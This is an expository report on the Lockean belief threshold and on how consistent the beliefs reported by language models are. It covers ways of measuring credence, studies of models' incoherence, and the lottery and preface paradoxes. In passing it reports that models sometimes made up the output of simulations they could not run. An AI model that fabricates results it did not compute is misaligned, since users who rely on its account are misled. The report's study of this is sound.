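# Lockean belief thresholds and the consistency of reported beliefs in AI systems

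## Credence, belief and assertion

In epistemology, the Lockean thesis holds that one should believe a proposition if and only if one is sufficiently confident that it is true. Richard Foley named it in the early 1990s after some remarks in Book IV of John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. The thesis connects whether someone believes, disbelieves or is undecided about a proposition to how confident they are in it. It is relevant to AI because language models compute with probabilities, while their users mostly read sentences.

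Outright belief is the yes-or-no attitude of regarding a proposition as true. One can also disbelieve the proposition or withhold judgment. Credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. Jackson, in *The relationship between belief and credence*, gives an example to support keeping both notions. She believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but her credence is about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.9 in the second.

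Suppose an AI assistant reads the logs after a server outage and considers three mutually exclusive causes. It assigns a probability of 0.48 to a database fault, 0.27 to a network fault and 0.25 to a bad software release. These add up to 1, so it assigns no probability to any other cause. The engineer on duty asks what happened.

The assistant could report only its probabilities, and sometimes it should, but often that is not enough. The incident log has one line for the cause, the engineer has to decide which team to wake, and whatever the assistant writes now becomes a premise for what it writes next. Julia Staffel, whom Jackson cites, argues that belief meets a similar need in people, who have finite capacities and cannot carry every small chance of error through a long piece of reasoning, so they rule some out. Even an assistant that reports only probabilities is making plain claims,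 since "The chance of a database fault is 0.48" is one and can be wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines assertion as the act of claiming that something is the case. A person can utter a sentence without asserting it. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella sellers in the street" utters the words "it is raining" but leaves open whether it is. Someone reading aloud need not be asserting the words either, and Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this in *Assertion and Belief* to test whether language models can distinguish asserting a sentence from merely uttering it. They used a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because to assert something is to present oneself as believing it or having grounds for it. Zheng and colleagues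 asked 12 models whether such sentences make sense, first when a speaker sincerely states them and then when she reads the opening claim off a worksheet and adds the disclaimer as her own comment. The worksheet raised acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence, the gains were 6 and 15 points. Most of the models therefore respond to whether a speaker is asserting, though their written reasoning suggests that they recall a rule about Moore's paradox rather than work out what the speaker thinks. The same distinction applies to what models themselves write. A model that writes dialogue for a story or translates a sentence is not asserting what the words say, so a threshold for assertion does not apply to them.

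Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. A reported belief is what a system states as true or says it believes, whatever its inner state. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses a similar notion, "stated belief", for a model's response to a question about what it believes. Credence is harder to identify. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), but *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that these probabilities are not in themselves strengths of belief in a proposition. The assistant's credence of 0.48 therefore has to come from somewhere else, and for now the example stipulates it.

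### Foley's thesis and its readings

Foley made two claims, which Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, keeps apart. The Threshold View says what belief is: to believe a proposition is just to be confident enough of it. The Lockean thesis proper concerns rationality. In Foley's words, "it is epistemically rational for us to believe a proposition just in case" a degree of confidence that amounts to belief would be rational as well. ("Just in case" is philosophers' English for "if and only if".) Write P(p) for the credence in p, and t for the threshold, the credence that a proposition must exceed. The rule is then:

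believe p if and only if P(p) > t.

Some authors write ≥ in place of >, which makes a difference only when a credence sits exactly on the threshold.

Others, including Dorst in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, use the name "Lockean thesis" for both of Foley's claims. Dorst distinguishes a metaphysical reading from a normative one. The two readings differ about a man who is only 20% confident that his lost dog is alive but still believes that it is. On the metaphysical reading, he cannot exist, because belief is high credence. On the normative reading, he may well exist but is irrational, because belief ought to match high credence. Jackson notes that the normative reading is also compatible with the view that belief and credence are separate attitudes, neither reducible to the other.

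The normative reading is the useful one for an AI system, because a rule for choosing what to assert can be good or bad whether or not the system following it believes anything.

Silva finds little agreement on how high a "sufficiently high" credence is, beyond its being somewhere between 0.5 and 1. The lower limit, at least, has a clear reason. With a threshold of 0.45, the assistant would have to believe both that the database caused the outage (credence 0.48) and that it did not (0.52).

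Dorst thinks everyday belief requires a credence fairly low in that range. His evidence is how people talk. They say "think" far more often than "believe" (95 times to 3 in the conversations he counted), but the two verbs seem to apply in the same cases, since "Tim thinks the dog is outside, but he doesn't believe she is" sounds wrong. And people say "I think it will" about rain when the forecast gives a 70% chance. Many philosophers disagree. For some of them, believing something means ruling out that it is false, or relying on it as a premise, and a 70% chance doesn't justify either. Dorst grants that there is an important attitude of that kind but denies that it is belief. The dispute is partly about a word, but designers still have to address it, because a user may rely on "the database failed" as a premise when the assistant meant only "I think so".

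The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes the Lockean thesis as ambiguous about whether the threshold t is fixed. A single threshold could apply to every rational agent in every situation, each agent could have her own, which would measure how bold she is in forming beliefs, or the threshold could depend on the context. Dorst's variable threshold can also differ between propositions. A fixed threshold is simpler, but any particular value looks arbitrary, since it is hard to justify choosing 0.9 over 0.89. A variable threshold handles this objection better, but Jackson points out a drawback. If the threshold changes with the stakes, then whether someone believes something also depends on the stakes, even when the evidence and the confidence stay the same.

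### Calibration, coherence and consistency

A threshold only sorts the credences it is applied to, so those credences have to be good, and they can go wrong in two largely unrelated ways.

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true, so 70% of the claims to which it assigns 0.7 are true. If a calibrated assistant assigns 0.48 to a database fault after each of a hundred outages, about 48 of the outages should turn out to be database faults. A system's credences are probabilistically coherent when they satisfy the axioms of probability. An assistant that assigns 0.48 to "the database did it" and 0.60 to "the database did not do it" is incoherent, because the credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1. Coherent credences can still be badly calibrated. For example, someone who assigns 0.9 to heads and 0.1 to tails on every toss of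 a fair coin is coherent, but heads comes up only about half the time.

The evidence on language models' credences is mixed. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that models can often estimate how likely their own answers are to be correct. It also cites a 2025 study by Freedman and Toni, which suggests that the credences models report in particular claims break basic axioms of probability.

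In the outage example the assistant is coherent by stipulation. That settles its credence in each denial:

| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| The database caused the outage | 0.48 |
| The network caused the outage | 0.27 |
| The release caused the outage | 0.25 |
| The database did not cause the outage | 0.52 |
| The network did not cause the outage | 0.73 |
| The release did not cause the outage | 0.75 |

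The remaining terms apply to the claims that a system actually makes. Pairwise consistency means never holding both a proposition and its negation. An assistant violates it by writing "it was the network" in one paragraph and "it was not the network" in the next. Joint consistency is stricter and means that all the claims in a set can be true together. Suppose the assistant asserts all three denials in the lower half of the table. None of them negates another, and any two could be true together, but all three could not, since one of the causes must be the right one. The set is therefore pairwise consistent but not jointly consistent.

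A set of beliefs is deductively closed if it includes everything that follows logically from those beliefs. If the assistant believes that either the database or the network failed, and that the network did not fail, closure requires it to believe that the database failed.

A threshold guarantees part of closure, because a proposition is never more probable than something it entails. When "the database failed" clears the threshold, "the database or the network failed" does too. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) notes that, for beliefs picked out by a threshold, full closure is equivalent to closure under conjunction, the rule that whoever believes p and believes q also believes "p and q". A threshold doesn't guarantee this, because a conjunction can be much less probable than each of its conjuncts. In Silva's example, twelve independent claims each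 have a probability of 0.9, but their conjunction has a probability of 0.9¹², or roughly 0.28. An agent who believes all twelve and respects closure also believes the conjunction, which is much more likely false than true. The lottery and preface paradoxes arise from this problem. Closure also makes joint inconsistency much more serious, because in classical logic an inconsistent set entails everything. With closure, the three denials about the outage commit the assistant to every claim, including both halves of every contradiction.

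### Three senses of "context"

People use "context" for several things that can affect what a system ought to say, including the question it is asked. Suppose an assistant gives the database a probability of 0.48 of being the cause, far ahead of either of the other two candidates. With the same probabilities, the most likely answer to "Which of the three was it?" is the database, but the more likely answer to "Was it the database?" is no, because the probability that it was something else is 0.52.

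The threshold for acting also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a needless database repair is a loss of 1 and a missed fault is a loss of r, and let z be the credence that the database is at fault. Leaving the database alone has an expected loss of z × r, and repairing it has an expected loss of 1 − z. Repairing is therefore better when z × r > 1 − z, or equivalently when z > 1/(r + 1). The threshold is one third for r = 2 and 5% for r = 19. These thresholds for action can be well below any plausible threshold for belief, so an engineer may sensibly repair a database that she thinks is probably fine.

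The third is the text in the system's context: the logs, the earlier conversation and its own working so far. New text can provide evidence, as when a further log line points to the release, but it can also put pressure on the system. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* distinguishes text in which another agent tries to change the model's position from text that the model takes in through ordinary reading or research.

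The assistant could tell the engineer "It was the database", which names the most likely cause but is more likely false than true. "It was not the release" is the statement in the table most likely to be true, but it doesn't help her much in working out what to fix. The assistant could also say that it doesn't know, but that leaves out the difference between 0.48 and 0.25. Each reply suits some thresholds and contexts, and the same assistant may give one to the engineer at night and another to her manager in the morning. Can an AI system decide what to assert using a Lockean threshold that varies by proposition and context, without contradicting itself from one context to another?

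An assistant may withdraw an assertion because its threshold rose or because its credence fell. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the assistant has told an engineer that the release did not cause the outage, a claim with credence 0.75. If she replies that leaving a bad release in place would corrupt customer data, the assistant might raise its threshold to 0.9 and stop making the claim. Its credence is still 0.75, so this is a threshold shift. If she instead pastes in a log line that makes the release look more suspicious, the credence might drop to 0.6, below the original threshold. This is a credence shift. The engineer sees the same retraction in both cases, but the assistant's estimate of what happened changes only in the second, so only then is it fair to ask what evidence changed it.

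A single pair of answers can't show whether a model's degree of belief changed or its decision threshold did. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* counts any change in stated belief or behaviour after new text as a "belief shift", which includes both. Separating them requires many answers about the same case. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 different prompts for each of 500 cases in each of three fields (kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments). Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, and many of these stated the decision threshold or implied it through penalties for errors or betting odds. Smolin and Wilder then fitted one hidden degree of belief per case and one threshold per decision prompt. For the most capable models, the fitted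 degree of belief predicted withheld answers well, putting cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, against 50% by chance. Of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, kept closest to the thresholds in its instructions. The weaker models strayed further and often had higher thresholds when the same decision was presented as a bet.

That is evidence that a capable model can shift its threshold on request without changing its credence. Credences also moved, without any new outside evidence, in an experiment by Smolin and Wilder. They had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about a case several times from the same starting text, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each run. About half of the variation in a model's answers for a given case came from differences between its runs of reasoning.

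## Which probability the threshold is applied to

So far this report has assumed that the assistant's credence in a database fault is 0.48. Anyone who builds such an assistant needs a source for this number, and a language model provides at least four probabilities that could be used. These often differ, so the same claim can meet the threshold on one probability and miss it on another.

### Four ways to read off a credence

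The designer can ask "Did the database fail?" and look up the probability the model gives to "Yes" as the next token, which takes the least compute. She can also ask the model how confident it is and use the number it writes. Or she can ask the same question many times and count the answers, so that a model that answers "Yes" in 48 of 100 independent runs has a credence of 0.48.

A probe is a small separate model that estimates whether a language model represents a sentence as true. Its input is the language model's internal activations rather than the text the language model writes. Activations are the intermediate numbers the language model computes as it processes the sentence.

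Some of the disagreement comes from settings that have nothing to do with the evidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, discuss the temperature, T, which the user chooses. The network gives each token a score x, and the probability of token k is

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ_i e^(x_i/T).

Suppose the one-word answers "database", "network" and "release" have probabilities of 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.63, 0.20 and 0.17. An assistant that samples its own answers and applies a threshold of 0.6 to their frequencies would now blame the database, although neither the logs nor the model's weights have changed. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the whole vocabulary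 rather than only the most likely tokens. This removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that the frequencies track a credence.

### What the numbers measure

*Are language models rational?* defines credence from next-token probabilities alone, through a rule named the Minimal Assent Connection. The starting point is the probability of "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?". That is too low, because the model might also assent with "yeah" or "indeed", so the definition adds up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, as(p). The sum is still too low, since some of the probability goes to replies that avoid the question. The definition therefore also adds up the ways of dissenting, ds(p), and takes the ratio:

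cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model gives a probability of 0.36 to assent, 0.24 to dissent and 0.40 to everything else, its credence is 0.36/0.60, or 0.6. In practice, counting only "yes" and "no" as assent and dissent may be close enough.

The definition deliberately leaves out hedged replies such as "I am quite sure that p". Counting them towards a model's credence would partly settle in advance whether the model's hedges match its credence, which should be an open question. The definition also covers only what a model reveals in its answers, so it fails for a model that can lie.

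Keeling and Street reject a principle with the same form. They argue that words like "probably" and "unsure" express attitudes to the claim just as "yes" and "no" do, so nobody can discard them as irrelevant. In the example, the credence of 0.6 looks too high if most of the remaining 0.40 is on "probably not". Including the hedges is hard because there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". A model can also give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", though the questions mean the same thing. The Minimal Assent Connection fixes one wording, which makes the credence well defined but somewhat arbitrary, and an assistant's users choose their own wording.

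Keeling and Street make three claims. The semantic one is that researchers who say a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally. One could object that an engineer may only want a well-calibrated number, whatever it reflects. Keeling and Street reply that researchers in this field say they want honest models and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a calibrated expert. That seems right about the researchers, but a designer choosing a rule for assertion can take the engineer's view. She needs numbers that make the rule work, and these need not be credences in the psychological sense.

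Their metaphysical claim is that language models may well have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Credences could explain how a model navigates a simulated environment using text commands and then describes its layout, but so could statistical patterns in language. Probes can use a model's activations to classify sentences as true or false with better-than-chance accuracy. This shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that they contain a degree of confidence for each proposition.

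The third claim is epistemic: even if models have credences, the usual methods may fail to measure them. Keeling and Street argue against relying on stated confidence because the model samples the number it writes, so chance partly decides which number appears. This argument is weaker than their case against output probabilities, since a noisy measurement can still be informative and the noise is sometimes small. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, put forecasting questions to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, five times each, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes. However, a model can misreport its credence in the same way every time.

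Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for belief inside the model instead. Economists can elicit a person's credences by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't collect the money. Researchers can, however, inspect and edit every number in its computation. The paper sets four conditions for counting an internal representation as belief-like, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

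*Accuracy* requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly true where the model ought to know the answer. This is hard to test because usable test questions have settled answers, and on such questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined the kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained for accuracy. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but between 40 and 60% of the time once the test included negations like "Paris is not the capital of France".

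*Coherence* requires that credences roughly obey the axioms of probability and do not change when someone rewords a sentence. Researchers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. But coherence is too weak by itself, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could pass these checks as well as a representation of what is true.

*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work for cities, numbers and job applicants alike. Without it, nobody could use a probe where the right answer is unknown, which is where a probe would be most useful. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction in activation space seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity. They also accept that the condition is partly about our convenience, since a model could track truth piecemeal,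 in a way we find hard to decode.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by editing the activations. If they flip the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should give worse advice about rain. But the expected effect depends on the model's goal, and a deceptive model relies on true beliefs as much as an honest one. No comprehensive test exists yet. The condition still matters for assertion, because a threshold on a number the model doesn't use when it writes would filter its claims by something unrelated to them.

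### Calibrated and still contradictory

Suppose the designer chooses one of the four methods and tests it on 100 claims about past outages. The model gives each claim a probability of 0.7, and 70 turn out to be true, so it is perfectly calibrated on her test. She didn't ask about the negations, and the model would have given each of those 0.7 as well. With a threshold of 0.6, the model may then assert both "the database failed" and "the database did not fail" about the same outage, on the same evidence and in the same conversation.

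Testing the negations too would expose this model, since only half of the 200 statements to which it gives 0.7 are true. But it wouldn't expose every such model. Consider one that answers like this:

| Number of cases | Credence in the claim | Credence in its negation | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 15 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

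The model gives 0.7 to 50 of the claims, of which 35 are true, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are true. The figures for the negations are the same. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated on the claims, the negations and the two combined, yet with a threshold of 0.6 it counts as believing both a claim and its negation in 30 of the 100 cases. Calibration is an average over many statements, so it does not guarantee coherence, which requires the credences within each case to be consistent with one another.

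Coherence would prevent these contradictions, because credences in a claim and its negation that add up to 1 can't both exceed a threshold of 0.5 or more. Both can exceed a threshold t only if their sum is greater than 2t. The sum has to exceed 1.2 at a threshold of 0.6 and 1.8 at a threshold of 0.9, so with a high threshold, credences can be quite incoherent without a claim and its negation both counting as beliefs. Even perfect coherence doesn't guarantee that all the beliefs are jointly consistent.

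Incoherence also reduces accuracy. *Are language models rational?* cites a 1998 proof by the philosopher James Joyce that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case. The Brier score measures accuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counted as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. A credence of 0.7 that the database failed and 0.7 that it did not gives a score of 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 whether or not it failed. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50 either way. On this argument, coherence is a norm for any model that aims at truth, but not part of the definition of credence. The norm does not apply to a model that has only learned to predict text, since the text it learned from contradicts itself.

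### How incoherent the numbers are

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a system that its developer, TypeSafe, says it trained for calibrated decisions. Jev answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with a probability instead of text. They compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, on 160 items with three possible labels each. In 100 items, one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. The other 60 were medical research questions with an affirmative, negative or inconclusive answer. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not, giving 480 pairs of questions. They took Qwen's credences both from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token and, separately, from the probabilities it stated.

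| Source of the credence | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Pairs with both above 0.5 | Pairs with both below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.054 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.736 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 1.054 | 47 | 10 |

When a threshold is applied to a model's probabilities, the direction of their error matters as much as its size. Qwen's first-token probabilities are the least coherent, but the two probabilities in a pair usually add up to less than 1. A system that asserts only what clears a threshold of 0.5 would therefore assert neither claim in 196 pairs and contradict itself by asserting both in just 4. The probabilities Qwen states are less than half as far from coherence on average, but they would produce 47 contradictions. The first-token method loses this advantage if the system denies claims in which it has low credence,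 because it would then deny both claims in those 196 pairs.

Since the first-token method is close to the yes-or-no version of the Minimal Assent Connection, the experiment also shows roughly what credences that account would assign. For the label "entailment", Qwen's average credence is 0.11 that it applies and 0.42 that it doesn't, although the two should sum to 1. A defender of the account can attribute this to the model's irrationality, but it is harder to explain why the same model leans the other way when it states its credence. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the method used to measure credence.

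A stricter threshold would reduce the number of contradictions from Jev. In 22 of its 31 contradictory pairs, its credence in the claim is below 0.7, so a threshold of 0.7 would remove at least those 22. A stricter threshold would probably have less effect with Qwen's stated probabilities, 70% of which are either 0.95 or 0.05.

Jev does worse when there are three possible answers. Its separate credences in the three labels add up to 1.14 on average, and the total exceeds 1 on 159 of the 160 items. A single multiple-choice question avoids this, because Jev's answers to it always add up to 1, but they differ from its yes-or-no answers by about 0.09. Li and colleagues therefore advise against mixing probabilities from different forms of question in one decision rule. The outage assistant would do better to ask one question about all three causes and subtract its credence in each cause from 1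 to get its credence in the denial. The study did not control for paraphrase, so some of the measured incoherence may be a response to the questions' wording rather than their logic.

A claim and its negation are only one test of coherence. Andrews and Sarkar test a whole set of credences at once by treating them as betting odds. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti one exists exactly when the credences are incoherent. Their measure is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked:

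ℓ = max_b min_ω Σ_i b_i (e_i(ω) − p_i), with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

Here p_i is the model's credence in event i, b_i is the stake on that event (negative for a bet against it), and e_i(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it doesn't. A linear program finds the best bets. If the model has a credence of 0.7 in both an event and its negation, the bettor stakes half a unit against each. She collects 0.35 twice and pays out 0.5 once, for a certain profit of 0.2.

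Andrews and Sarkar also show that ℓ is the distance to the nearest coherent set of credences, measured by the largest change to any one credence. In the example, the nearest coherent set is 0.5 and 0.5, which changes each credence by 0.2. If every credence is within ℓ of its value in a coherent set, the credences in a claim and its negation add up to at most 1 + 2ℓ. A designer can therefore prevent the system from believing both by setting the threshold at 0.5 + ℓ or higher.

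The data cover 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date in late 2025. For each stock-day, a model was given the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked, in separate sessions, about 14 possible events for the next return. These events were built from four ranges and their combinations, such as "between −1 and 1 standard deviations". In one case GPT-OSS-120B gave 0.4000 to the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the two together, which should have been 0.7833. The guaranteed profit was 0.011.

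That case was unusually bad for GPT-OSS-120B. Its average profit was 0.002, the lowest of 15 models, which included newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.199, which is about what credences of 0.7 in both a claim and its negation would yield. By the bound above, the threshold would have to be about 0.7 at that profit to avoid counting a model as believing both a claim and its negation, but barely more than 0.5 at a profit of 0.002. These are averages, so individual cases can need a higher threshold. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but testing accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the hundredfold difference in coherence.

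Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B by adding one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, each of which should have made little or no difference to it. Most of the notes increased incoherence significantly, and the worst raised it by an order of magnitude. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had an effect, as did a remark that the requester's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the requester admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of "around 70%". The 70% may have acted as an anchor, pulling every answer towards 0.7, including those for both an event and its complement, though the experiment doesn't establish the mechanism. Adding relevant information also raised incoherence, slightly for the company's name and a lot for a news headline.

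Asking all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found something similar with questions about future political, economic and social events. They built 30 scenarios, ten for each of three requirements: that probabilities add up correctly, that an event is never more probable than one it entails, and that two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. When they asked the related questions in separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B violated the requirements more than half the time in almost every combination of model and requirement. Within one dialogue, Gemini's rate fell to 10% and Gemma's to one scenario out of 30. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no representation that persists across chats to apply them to. The coherence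 within a dialogue may therefore come partly from fitting new answers to earlier ones. A model that has already given an event a probability of 0.7 can give its negation 0.3, whether or not 0.7 was a good estimate.

Coherent credences can also respond badly to evidence. Filbry and colleagues invented a world of protein classes and experiments in which they could calculate the correct probabilities exactly, then gave models the starting probabilities and the experimental results. Without step-by-step reasoning, every model they tested drifted from the correct values and ended up giving the true class a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner would. With reasoning, recent models came very close to the correct values. In a harder version that required simulation, models sometimes made up the output of simulations they couldn't run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could execute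 code, it ran real simulations and nearly matched the correct probabilities.

### One degree of belief or many

These results might suggest that a language model has no credence at all, only a collection of responses to prompts. Smolin and Wilder's experiment, which inferred one hidden degree of belief per case from answers to 16 prompts, is evidence against that for the most capable models. Their statistical model leaves little room for a spurious fit. Apart from random variation, each stated probability has to match the hidden degree of belief z, and the chance of choosing an action has to follow

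logit Pr(action) = a + b × logit(z),

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds z/(1 − z), and a and b are constants for each prompt. The action becomes more likely than not once z passes a threshold fixed by a and b. In capable models the switch was sharp, close to what a Lockean rule would produce.

Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions from stated probabilities, and stated probabilities from decisions. For capable models, a single hidden degree of belief per case accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the withheld answers, and allowing two hidden numbers per case brought no detectable improvement. For these models, the predictions still explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation when the decision was framed in a new way or came from a new field. The predictions transferred much less well in weaker models.

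Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities measure the hidden belief relatively well, especially in capable models, which counts against Keeling and Street's doubts about such reports. This evidence is limited because all 16 prompts for a case concern the same unknown, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. A model could answer all of them from a single number and still give inconsistent credences to related claims.

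The threshold could be applied to the credence of the model as a whole or to that of an instance, meaning the model together with the particular text in front of it. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's degree of belief can change meaningfully as it reasons, so the two credences can differ. Frequency over fresh runs measures something like an average across instances, while a probability stated at the end of a run measures the credence of that instance. Suppose that in tonight's conversation the outage assistant reaches a credence of 0.8 that the database caused the outage, although fresh runs on the same logs would average 0.48. With a threshold of 0.6, it blames the database if the rule uses the instance's credence but not if it uses the model's. The instance's credence fits better with whatever else the assistant says tonight, but tomorrow's instance may reach a different number from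 the same logs.

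## One fixed threshold and the lottery and preface paradoxes

From here on, we assume that the assistant's credences are coherent and that it applies one threshold, of at least one half, to every claim. It then never believes both a proposition and its negation, but it may still believe a larger set of claims that cannot all be true. This happens in the lottery and preface paradoxes, both from around 1960.

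### The lottery paradox

Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, traces the lottery paradox to a talk that the philosopher Henry Kyburg gave in 1959. Imagine a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. The following premises simplify a reconstruction by Silva:

1. *Odds.* For each ticket, it is rational to have a credence of 0.999 that it will lose.
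2. *Sufficiency.* If it is rational to have a high enough credence in a proposition, it is rational to believe it, and 0.999 is high enough.
3. *Conjunction.* If it is rational to believe p and rational to believe q, it is rational to believe "p and q".
4. *Rules.* It is rational to believe that one ticket will win, because the rules guarantee it.
5. *Pairwise consistency.* It is never rational to believe both a proposition and its negation.

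By Odds and Sufficiency, it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 1,000. By Conjunction, it is then rational to believe that every ticket will lose. But by Rules, it is also rational to believe that one ticket will win, so Pairwise consistency fails.

Kyburg rejected Conjunction and jokingly called the insistence on it everywhere "conjunctivitis". Others reject Sufficiency. Raising the threshold slightly doesn't help, because a bigger lottery recreates the paradox. Kyburg's 1970 version has a million tickets, enough for any threshold below 0.999999. Kyburg argued in 1963 that believing only what is certain would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. Suspending judgment about lottery tickets can also do harm. In Makinson's example, a man who won't believe that his friend's tickets will lose says nothing while the friend spends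 himself into bankruptcy.

One can also reject Sufficiency by accepting that belief does not require certainty but denying that odds alone ever justify belief. Anyone who takes this view has to explain why odds are not enough.

### The preface paradox

In 1964 Makinson, then a graduate student, was reading a mathematics textbook whose author took responsibility in the preface for the errors that surely remained. The author believed each statement in the book and also believed that at least one of them was false. Makinson published the puzzle the following year. Suppose the book contains 1,000 independent statements. The premises, again adapted from Silva, are:

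1. *Support.* It is rational for the author to believe each statement, since she has checked it.
2. *Conjunction.* As before.
3. *Necessity.* It is rational to believe a proposition only if it is rational to have a high enough credence in it.
4. *Fallibility.* It is rational for her to be highly confident that the book contains an error.
5. *Coherence.* It is never rational to be highly confident of both a proposition and its negation.

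Support and Conjunction imply that it is rational to believe the whole book is true. Necessity then implies that it is rational to be highly confident that the whole book is true, but Fallibility and Coherence together imply that it is not.

The lottery paradox challenges Sufficiency and the preface paradox challenges Necessity, the two halves of the Lockean thesis. Rejecting Conjunction blocks both arguments, so it is the natural choice for a Lockean.

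The alternatives are less attractive. Without Necessity, the author may believe that her whole book is true while being almost sure that it isn't. Silva thinks it would be strange to give up Coherence if the purpose of the Lockean thesis is to connect belief with probability. Denying Fallibility ignores the well-known fact that long books usually contain errors. The author could also stop believing some of the statements, but Makinson points out that she would have to cut so many to make the risk of error negligible that her book would be very short.

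Even without Conjunction, the author's beliefs are inconsistent. She no longer has to believe that the whole book is true, but she still believes every statement in it and also that one of them is false. Makinson concluded in 1965 that this is rational even though she knows that her beliefs can't all be true. Frank Ramsey had made nearly the same observation in 1929, that we can be nearly certain of each of many claims and also nearly certain that one of them is false.

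### How high the threshold must be

The size of a set of claims determines how high a threshold must be to prevent joint inconsistency. Suppose n claims cannot all be true. At least one is false however things turn out, so the expected number of false claims is at least 1. That expected number is the sum of the claims' probabilities of being false, whether or not the claims are independent:

Σ_i (1 − P(p_i)) ≥ 1.

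The n claims' probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, so at least one claim has a probability of 1/n or more of being false. The assistant's credence in that claim is at most (n − 1)/n. If the threshold is (n − 1)/n or higher and belief requires a credence above it, the assistant never believes all n claims. The same sum gives a condition for claims with unequal thresholds.

No lower threshold guarantees consistency for every set of n claims. In a fair lottery with n tickets, each claim of the form "this ticket will lose" has a credence of exactly (n − 1)/n, so any lower threshold counts all of them as beliefs. The claim that one ticket will win is certain, so it adds nothing to the sum of the uncertainties.

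For two claims (n = 2), the formula gives one half. A threshold of one half or more therefore prevents the assistant from believing both a claim and its negation, or any other two claims that exclude each other, such as "the database caused the outage" and "the network caused the outage". For three claims, the formula gives two thirds. The assistant's three denials about the outage have credences of 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75. A threshold of two thirds excludes the first, the denial that the database was at fault, and the other two can both be true.

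Conversely, a set of claims that each have a credence above t can be inconsistent only if it has more than 1/(1 − t) members.

| Threshold | Smallest inconsistent set the assistant can believe |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 claims |
| 0.75 | 5 claims |
| 0.9 | 11 claims |
| 0.99 | 101 claims |
| 0.999 | 1,001 claims |

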